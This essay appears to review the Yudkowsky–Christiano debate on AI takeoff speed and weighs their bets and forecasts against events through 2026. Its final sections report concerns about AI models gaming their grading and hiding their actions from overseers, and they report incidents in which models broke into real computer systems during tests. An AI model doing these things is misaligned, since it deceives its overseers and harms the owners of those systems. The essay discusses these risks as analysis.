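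### Five bets that nobody signed

On 14 September, Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex would climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky had no rival forecast, and said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to pick a number and bet on whether revenue would end up above or below it, because only big jumps in value would surprise him more than they surprised Yudkowsky. They also considered betting on whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps, but could not say how to measure jumpiness. Each also saw that revenue could mislead, because slow adoption could hide a jump in ability and competition could keep earnings far below the value of the product.

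Christiano's number turned out to be much too low. Starting from $10 million in 2022, yearly doubling gives $160 million in 2026. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. By February 2026 the rate had passed $2.5 billion. Going from $10 million to $2.5 billion takes eight doublings, and the industry's revenue grew that much in under four years. This is weaker evidence against Christiano's theory than against his number, because he mainly denied that a small investment would suddenly bring in a fortune. Anthropic was spending billions of dollars a year, and several rivals sold similar tools.

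AI companions, the other product Yudkowsky might have bet on, have done much worse so far. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. The winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million.

On 21 September, Christiano offered to bet on any quantity or yes-or-no question that Yudkowsky chose. He suggested the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, robotics, wages and the price of computing. Yudkowsky answered, "I don't think I know numbers." Cotra then tried to find a specific prediction on which they differed.

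She first asked whether anyone would train a model with 10 trillion parameters before the end of the world. Yudkowsky did not answer until the question came up again in his conversation with Shulman, when he said that of course somebody would, which left nothing to bet on. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described such a model within weeks. They had trained it in about ten days on 512 chips, using a design that activates only part of the network at a time.

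She next suggested MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, released that March. Christiano said he would look at how scores rose with model size and guess how large models would become. Yudkowsky wouldn't bet until he knew that Christiano's forecast differed from the one he would have made himself. He did not necessarily expect a two-year trend on a benchmark to break.

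The trend in scores on the MATH benchmark broke nine months later, in June 2022, when Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, had reported a best score of 6.9%. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Google had trained an existing language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common of its many answers to each problem. Professional forecasters recruited the year before by Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley had expected a score of 12.7%. A commenter on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* cited the result as progress far beyond the forecasts. Yudkowsky would very probably have won a bet against the trend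 in model size, though Christiano might have forecast a higher score than the trend implied.

Yudkowsky suggested options instead. The buyer of an option pays a small premium and collects a large sum if something moves far enough. He argued that Christiano should sell cheap insurance against benchmark scores jumping above their trends if he thought the world was orderly. Cotra objected that Christiano's view gave him no reason to sell below the market price. Insurance that pays $100 if an event with a 10% chance occurs is worth $10, and someone who buys it at that price expects to profit only if they think the event is more likely than 10%. Yudkowsky thought the world was jumpy but did not say how jumpy, so they could not identify a price they disagreed about.

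Cotra's last idea was to choose several benchmarks and bet on how many would beat the trend in model size within two or three years. This was the best of the five ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gives each of ten independent benchmarks a 10% chance of beating the trend and Yudkowsky gives each 25%. The chance that three or more beat it is then 7% for Christiano and 47% for Yudkowsky. That result would favour Yudkowsky by nearly 7 to 1, whereas a bet on one benchmark would favour him by only 2.5 to 1 if that benchmark beat the trend.

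When Cotra raised the idea again in "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected researchers to tune their systems to whatever people measured, which would keep the published trends smooth. Above all, he expected that he and Christiano would base their probabilities on the same past data. He imagined pointing to a trend and Christiano promptly adopting it, which would leave them nothing to bet on.

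### Whether either man could claim a better record

Rohin Shah thought that the two views agree on nearly everything that happens before the threshold Yudkowsky believed in. This explains most of the failures to find a bet. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that his more confident claims about AI concerned the last phase, after it "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere". To predict what would happen before then, he and Christiano both used the same methods as superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

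Christiano answered that if their methods agreed about everything before the end, neither could claim a better record. He was right, because events to which both views gave the same probability can't be evidence for one over the other. And if Yudkowsky's view had given AlphaGo a higher probability than Christiano's did, the same difference should have led to different forecasts about later systems.

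Yudkowsky had a partial defense, since his complaint might apply to Hanson and not to Christiano. When Christiano pressed him, Yudkowsky reworded it, saying that Christiano's style of reasoning seemed to fit the past badly when he tried to use it himself. That is weak evidence about how well the method works for Christiano. Yudkowsky also remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, but a reader found that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had put it at 65% just before the match.

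Yudkowsky conceded some credit to Christiano in November 2021, after they argued about EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games. Christiano said that he should gain a little credit every time something that looked dramatic turned out to be ordinary. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point", meaning a small amount of evidence in Christiano's favour. He partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news without allowing for the way such news is exaggerated.

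Shah's diagnosis slightly overstates the agreement, because the two did differ about how often a clever idea would produce a large gain. In the conversation of 22–24 September, Christiano said he would be surprised if an innovation helped more than quadrupling the computing power. When Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, Christiano looked up the original paper, which implied that the transformer needed roughly 100 times less computing power to reach the same quality of translation from English to German, and 10 times less from English to French. Christiano conceded that this was evidence against his view but expected such gains to shrink as fields became more crowded, while Yudkowsky expected more of them.

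They agreed on an example. If DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, at translation the next year with a tenth of the computing power, Christiano would count it as "a significant strike" against his view. No such result became widely known before Google merged the two laboratories in April 2023. Companies have since published much less about how they train their models, so outsiders can rarely make such a clear comparison.

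### Signs of the other man's world

Because the bets kept failing, Yudkowsky suggested working backwards from the end. Each would name events that would make him suspect the other was right, even if his own view allowed them. The table lists the main ones.

| Sign | Whose view it favours | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI project costs over $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly | Yes for data centres, no for individual training runs |
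| A single AI project costs $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 | No |
| Ordinary good programmers earn $20 million a year | Christiano's | No |
| The AI industry grows slowly | Yudkowsky's | No |
| AI looks very capable but adds little value | Yudkowsky's | Partly |
| AI passes a serious Turing test without economic impact | Yudkowsky's | No clear case |
| Performance breaks sharply away from the trend in model size | Yudkowsky's | Yes, on MATH |
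| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before sustained 7% world growth | Yudkowsky's, weakly | Yes |

**Spending.** Yudkowsky first applied the $50 billion figure to "particular AGI megaprojects" and later to money invested in one model, a difference that now matters. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 to $60 billion, so the site probably cost around $50 billion.

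Single training runs cost far less than Yudkowsky's threshold. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold. This estimate excludes experiments and salaries.

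The broader reading seems fairer, since a data centre is a single investment decision that companies make to build better AI. Yudkowsky gave odds only for the $10 trillion figure. If the odds are even at $50 billion and rise steadily with each doubling in cost, a $500 billion project favours Christiano by a little under 4 to 1. But Stargate will serve customers and train many models, and the $500 billion was planned rather than already spent, so the evidence is weaker than that. Early in 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors that they would together spend about $500 billion that year on capital projects, much of it for AI. Christiano had estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and research, would cost about $10 trillion.

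**Revenue.** Christiano expected AI to reach "absurd levels quite fast", so he said that low growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion a year later and over $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Fortune reported in December 2026 that it had reached about $50 billion, though it had barely changed in two months. This growth clearly favours Christiano's view.

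ChatGPT is the best candidate for a product that came out of nowhere. OpenAI reportedly took in less than $30 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and lost about $540 million. By the end of 2023 its annual rate of revenue was nearly four times that loss. That multiple is within the tenfold return Christiano had allowed for in cases picked for their success. AI companies still spend more than they earn. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web.

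Models that can solve famous problems in mathematics have not noticeably changed world economic growth, which looks more like what Yudkowsky expected. Revenue of $50 billion is about 0.04% of world output. Another sign that Christiano said would favor Yudkowsky's view was a giant project to automate a company's own work without much effect outside it. The leading laboratories' efforts to automate their research come close to that.

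But AI may look more capable than it is. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. If that is typical, much of the missing value comes from weaknesses in the models, whereas Christiano's sign requires AI that could do the work.

**Nvidia.** Christiano also predicted that Nvidia's markup on its chips, which he thought sold for ten times their cost, would shrink as others caught up. Yudkowsky did not dispute this, and said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, of about 65% in the year to January 2022, 75% in the year to January 2025 and 71% in the year after that. Its overall markup therefore grew between the first and last of those years, from 2.9 to 3.4 times direct costs. These figures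 cover everything Nvidia sells, so they cannot confirm a tenfold markup on AI chips.

Whether Christiano was right that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other AI companies depends on the period. He accepted TSMC as a comparison. Over the first year Nvidia fell by about two-fifths and TSMC by about a third, so he was slightly ahead. By the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares were worth roughly eight times as much as on the day of the conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times. Google has become a serious competitor, as he expected, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips. But demand grew so fast that Nvidia could keep its prices high. This was a failure for Christiano, who had expected competition to wear down large profits, and it shows that a company can keep a big lead even in a very well-funded industry.

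**The Turing test.** In Alan Turing's test, a judge talks to a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version with five-minute conversations for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

Christiano had asked for a much harder test, in which the judge would be about two standard deviations better than average at the task and would get several attempts to learn what gives a machine away. He also said that he did not expect AI to pass before world output had doubled in four years, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to pass before the end of the world. If AI passed while the economy was still growing at an ordinary rate, both of them would be wrong.

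He also proposed an easier test, an hour-long interview in which the judge checks only whether the system is as smart as a person. Yudkowsky thought GPT-6 or a similar model might pass it, more by fooling people than by being smart. The leading models of 2026 could probably pass it in many subjects, but they are too profitable to count as AI without economic value.

Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might fit his view better than Christiano's, since it has little to do with making money. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine proof would come before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave about a 40% chance that one would come before the end of the world if the end came within five years or so, and 65% if it took longer.

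A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, in a year of roughly 3% growth. If the proof counts as automated, and if Yudkowsky's figures are treated as forecasts of the same event, the result favours him by between 1.2 to 1 and 2 to 1. Christiano had said that such a proof would not be very surprising, because mathematics might be fairly easy for AI compared with other useful work. Yudkowsky had also suspected that existing techniques might solve this problem while AGI was still far off.

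### The Olympiad wager

The one numerical bet they settled on came from comments by readers and speakers in November 2021. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants work on six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. The IMO Grand Challenge asks for an AI that can win a gold medal. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all by "a bunch of shocking headlines" about theorem-proving in 2023, followed by success at the Olympiad in 2024. A reader pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus saw only about an 8% chance that the challenge would be met by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%.

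Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the International Math Olympiad could win gold, under the IMO challenge's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano first put the chance at less than 4%, then looked at past problems and medal thresholds. He described the resulting bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post of February 2022. Its final terms, quoted on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, put Christiano below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano kept his 4% for a harder feat, solving the hardest problem of one of those contests.

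A reader objected that the bet would be more impressive if Yudkowsky thought the event more likely than not. Yudkowsky answered that, apart from obvious cases, he rarely found anything he could predict with over 75% confidence. The low probabilities also make a gold medal stronger evidence than the lack of one. A gold medal favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence, as Christiano noted in the post. Four years without one would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, about 1.1 to 1.

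In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the time limits and scored 35, the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky won, and his guess of 2024 was only a year early. The Grand Challenge also asked for formal, computer-checkable proofs and an openly released program, which neither company provided. But Yudkowsky had excluded the release requirement from his forecast, and the wager was mainly about ability.

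The two had also used different deadlines during the discussion. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano explaining that Yudkowsky at one point spoke of the capability existing "by the end of 2025", while the final version required an AI built before that year's contest. The July result met both deadlines.

Christiano's 4% event did not happen, though it came close. In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. In 2025, the hardest problem under his rule was problem 6, and neither winning system solved it.

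How AI won gold also matters to the dispute. Yudkowsky had expected the challenge to need a new trick, like AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and search, and not just more investment. AlphaProof fits this quite well, since it learned to prove theorems with a method based on AlphaZero's. The 2025 winners were language models that reasoned at length in ordinary prose, built by two of the best-funded laboratories in the field. So the date favours Yudkowsky, but the gold medals did not come from a neglected area of AI. Christiano wrote in advance that a win would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, slightly more than one bit of evidence would justify.

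### How long AI takes to pass people

On 21 September, Yudkowsky forecast that the time AI needs to go from just managing a narrow task to beating the best people at it would keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go. He thought his view supported this general forecast, but only weakly. Christiano was keen to bet and suggested betting on how long AI would take to go from the level of a typical high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. He expected all such transitions to take years rather than decades. Yudkowsky worried that someone would collect the data and find that the times were shrinking, and that both men would then say they had predicted it.

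According to AI Impacts, programs took more than 40 years to cross the human range in chess, more than 30 in Go, and about five in mathematics.

| Date | Result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | A version of GPT-3 solves 55% of a set of school word problems | A bright middle-school student should solve them all |
| June 2022 | Minerva scores 50% on MATH | A computer science doctoral student scored about 40% |
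| July 2024 | DeepMind's systems score 28 at the Olympiad | Silver medal, but with extra time |
| July 2025 | Two systems score 35 at the Olympiad | Gold medal, roughly the top tenth of contestants |
| November 2026 | A proof found with AI settles the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians had failed for over 160 years |

People may have contributed a good deal to the proof in the last row, so that row alone would not show that AI had passed the best mathematicians. But in October 2026 OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and no human mathematician has ever worked on that scale.

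Comparing mathematics with the two board games strongly supports the forecast, but the choice of tasks matters. Image-recognition programs went from clearly worse than people to slightly better on a standard test in the few years up to about 2015, so mathematics did not set a record for speed. Self-driving cars have taken much longer and still fail in situations that most drivers handle. The times have not shrunk steadily from one task to the next, though they may be shrinking for tasks that need long chains of reasoning.

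Christiano's forecast of years rather than decades was also correct for mathematics, so both men can claim success on the general question, as Yudkowsky feared. They differed over how many years it would take, and Christiano committed himself on this by giving a gold medal less than an 8% chance by 2025. His forecast implied that the advance he had proposed, from high-school student to Olympiad medallist, would very probably take more than four years, but it took less. This is the same evidence that decided the wager, so it should count in Yudkowsky's favour only once.

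## What gradual progress would mean for safety, and how positions moved after 2021

The Olympiad wager was about when AI would reach a particular skill, but most people who followed the debate cared about the speed of AI progress because it affects how much anyone can do to prevent a disaster.

### Danger at any speed

In a discussion with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he worried more about AI than about engineered diseases. Christiano said he did, for a reason "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He argued that wiping out life with biology takes deliberate and fairly competent malice, and that the attempt can fail in many ways. With AI, people could lose control of the future just by creating competitors with different goals, and they would have to make a deliberate effort to avoid it. On this reasoning, the loss of control could as easily take ten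 years as a week.

Yudkowsky traced much of the threat to AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted", but he did not think slower progress would save anyone. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he imagined a company that makes a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months, after which everyone still dies. He expected that people who noticed the danger early would be unable to fix it, and that if they stopped, somebody else would carry on.

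Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mostly about the years before the danger. Christiano had written in 2018 that by then "probably everyone is already freaking out". In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he explained what he meant by things getting crazy. Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmakers would be bidding up the price of their inputs, and soaring share prices would fund much of this. Yudkowsky expected many people to be "looking around nervously" and privately wondering whether he had been right, while nobody could say so in public.

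They also disagreed about how much the last six months mattered. Yudkowsky saw only a "tiny utility" in Christiano's conceding the argument that late. Christiano said he cared a lot about those months and thought everything would probably be clearer by then. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice the obvious. But Christiano also gave perhaps a 50% chance that he would at some point think "oh no this is bad", while still not expecting a fast takeoff.

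### The Covid argument

Yudkowsky's main evidence about how societies respond was Covid-19. The pandemic came in fairly predictable waves and was obvious to everyone, yet American regulators kept working at their leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He accepted that the world was, in a sense, freaking out, but argued that this did not make sensible policies more likely, because politicians have their own ways of reacting.

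He had said more about governments in Ngo and Yudkowsky. Early in the pandemic, the American drug regulator stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests, although the official tests were giving bad results. The best rule he could draw from this was that a government will do exactly the wrong thing in some specific, unpredictable way. He thought it more than 50% likely that any particular government, such as the American or British one, would prepare for AGI no better than it had for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. The most cooperation he expected was at the level of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow installed a direct line between their leaders, and he doubted that they could manage even that today.

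Ngo suggested that the lesson could instead be that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid a small risk. Yudkowsky answered that the hospitals' tests were well established, and that governments this cautious would have banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The United States had paused federal funding for some of those experiments in 2014 but lifted the pause three years later, so the example partly supports each man's view. Ngo then asked what could have led anybody to forecast the lockdowns. "I didn't even realize that was an option!" Yudkowsky replied. He had expected the virus to spread unchecked.

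This is an important concession, because the lockdowns were one of the largest government interventions in peacetime history and came within weeks of the first deaths in many countries. They fit his narrower claim that governments don't act in advance. But a government that acts only after people have died can still be useful if the first deaths are few and the worst harm is some years away. The Covid argument is therefore much stronger for a fast takeoff than a slow one, and it can't show by itself that warning would be worthless.

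Yudkowsky also doubted that investors react in time. Markets were falling that September over the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had been reading about for several weeks. Christiano noted that the market had dropped 1.5% over a few days, after falling 2.5% over the previous two weeks. By those figures, more than half of the fall was gradual. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings in investments closer to Evergrande.

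### What depends on speed even so

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the speed of takeoff affects safety testing. In a slow takeoff, researchers can test AIs that are slightly less capable than people and see how they respond. Before a fast one, conventional wisdom still holds that powerful AI is thirty years away, and researchers must have alignment methods ready without having tried them on anything similar. Christiano agreed that advance preparation is more useful if takeoff is fast.

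Soares thought much of Ngo's hope lay in a "half-capable" period, after AI stops merely memorising shallow patterns and before it pursues goals with frightening effectiveness. People could learn practical alignment early in this period, and systems from the middle of it might help save the world. Yudkowsky did not expect the period to last long, though he admitted that nothing in his model ruled it out.

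More time before dangerous AI arrives makes it more likely that a serious but survivable accident will warn governments early enough for them to respond. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an accident that changes policy, and that governments take two years to respond. If dangerous AI is four years away, the accident has to happen in the first two years to help, and the chance of that is 36%. If dangerous AI is eight years away, the chance of an accident early enough to help is 74%. If it is one year away, no accident can come early enough.

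Yudkowsky doubted that such accidents would teach much. He pointed out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 could happen without someone first flying a small plane into a building and killing a hundred people. Even if that smaller attack had happened, it would not have produced a proportionate share of the response to 11 September. This is a good reason to put the yearly chance below 20%, but not at zero.

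In a fast takeoff, Alexander wrote, whoever has the first powerful AI controls what happens next. If they are careful, they can do everything right without persuading anybody. In a slow takeoff, many companies and governments compete, so there are many chances to influence events but nobody is in charge. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the world would be "VASTLY safer" if only two groups could ever build AGI, though he still put survival below 50%.

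To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each group has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others, and one careless group is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 81% with two groups, but only 35% with ten. Common rules could improve every group's chances, and a slow takeoff makes such rules more necessary while giving governments time to write them. Alexander concluded that the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

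He ended with the view of a LessWrong writer called Raemon, who thought gradual progress could be more frightening than a sudden jump. In a gradual world, a plan made today may not suit the circumstances by the time someone has to carry it out. Boring AI systems might kill everyone before any AI improves itself, and people who solved that problem would still have to face self-improving AI.

### How readers judged the debate

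Alexander announced the result as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Metaculus forecasters then gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about 4% lower than before the debate. In Rafael Harth's survey, which ran from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

Alexander called these results similar, but they match only in the direction of the change. The 69% forecast favours Christiano, while the median of 7 clearly favours Yudkowsky. The two groups also answered different questions, since someone can find Yudkowsky more persuasive about AI and still expect a four-year doubling to come first. Alexander mostly preferred Christiano's arguments. He advised preparing for both kinds of takeoff and worrying about which was likelier only where preparing for one interfered with preparing for the other.

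### New words for slow takeoff

Readers later complained that "slow takeoff" is misleading, since nobody living through a four-year doubling of the world economy would call it slow. One proposal was to say "smooth" and "sharp" takeoffs instead.

Others objected that smoothness and duration are different. Suppose it takes 3 × 10^33 operations to train an AI that transforms the economy and 10^34 to train a superintelligence. If the largest training runs grow a little more than threefold a year, the two systems arrive a year apart, and the takeoff is perfectly smooth but very short. The terms "long-duration" and "short-duration" takeoff would make the difference clear, but they are clumsy. The simpler "long takeoff" and "short takeoff" are easy to confuse with long and short timelines, the usual terms for how far away powerful AI is.

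The distinction is worth keeping, whatever the terms, because smooth progress makes tests on today's system a good guide to the next one, while a long takeoff gives people time to act on the results. A third suggestion was to measure AI's speed relative to people, who may learn from AI systems and use them to keep up. Progress that would overwhelm the institutions of 2021 might be manageable for people who already had years of help from AI.

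People still use the old terms and are still confused about them. In 2026 they were arguing about whether takeoff had begun. Some said it could not have, because the economy had not doubled. Others pointed to AI's effect on programming and mathematics as evidence that it had. One reply was that if takeoff had begun, it was the kind Christiano would call fast, because the rest of the world had not yet been transformed.

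### What the two men said later

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The difficulty they stress most is the gap between "before", when engineers can experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when their methods must work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. This argument doesn't require an AI that improves itself in hours, because even with gradual progress, some AI would be the first one strong enough to kill everyone.

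In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Collier complained that the authors had not fully explained some of their premises. In a comment on a reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she argued that their case still needs "some kind of radical discontinuity", though not necessarily the classic intelligence explosion. In her view, AI will keep improving until superintelligence arrives, so the people who build it will know more than we do now and live in a somewhat different world. A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, listed three questions that the book leaves open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

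Collier is right that the size of the gap matters. If the last safe system is almost identical to the first dangerous one, lessons from it are much more likely to carry over. They might still not, as with Yudkowsky's AI that behaves well only until it can hide everything it does. So a threshold is enough to create a risk, but to conclude that death is near-certain, one needs either a large jump or a further argument that methods developed on weak systems will fail anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on that argument.

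Yudkowsky's emphasis changed more than his view. He had already said in 2021 that the outcome would be fatal even without a sudden takeoff, and the book makes that claim central. It gives no date for superintelligence and treats the timing as much harder to predict than the outcome.

Christiano has since changed his forecast dates. In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a 15% chance that AI would be capable of building a structure to capture most of the sun's energy by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He gave no number, and some people would call even a 15% risk of takeover high. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning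 to game the grading. That can happen whether AI progress is gradual or sudden, so his worry is consistent with what he told Yudkowsky in 2021.

In the reported remarks, Christiano does not withdraw his belief in gradual progress. But the new date is hard to reconcile with his economic forecast, because it leaves very little time for world output to double first. If he sees a high risk within three years, his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, should be higher than the 40% to 50% he had already given.

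### Public and government reactions in 2026

Most American adults are concerned about how fast AI is developing, according to an October AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). This is closer to what Christiano expected than to Yudkowsky's picture of people who worry only in private.

Governments have also begun to respond to warnings. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents including records of safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency was using its ordinary consumer-protection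 powers, which were not designed for AI that might escape control.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

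Yudkowsky had told Ngo that two governments somewhere might get as far as a discussion between cabinet officials. The Paris Call already goes further, and the European Union has had a binding AI law since 2024. But his main comparison was with pandemics before 2020, and that comparison still looks right for the world as a whole. By 2020, nearly every country, including the United States and China, had accepted binding rules that required it to report dangerous outbreaks. Those rules did not stop Covid-19, and no similar agreement yet covers AI.
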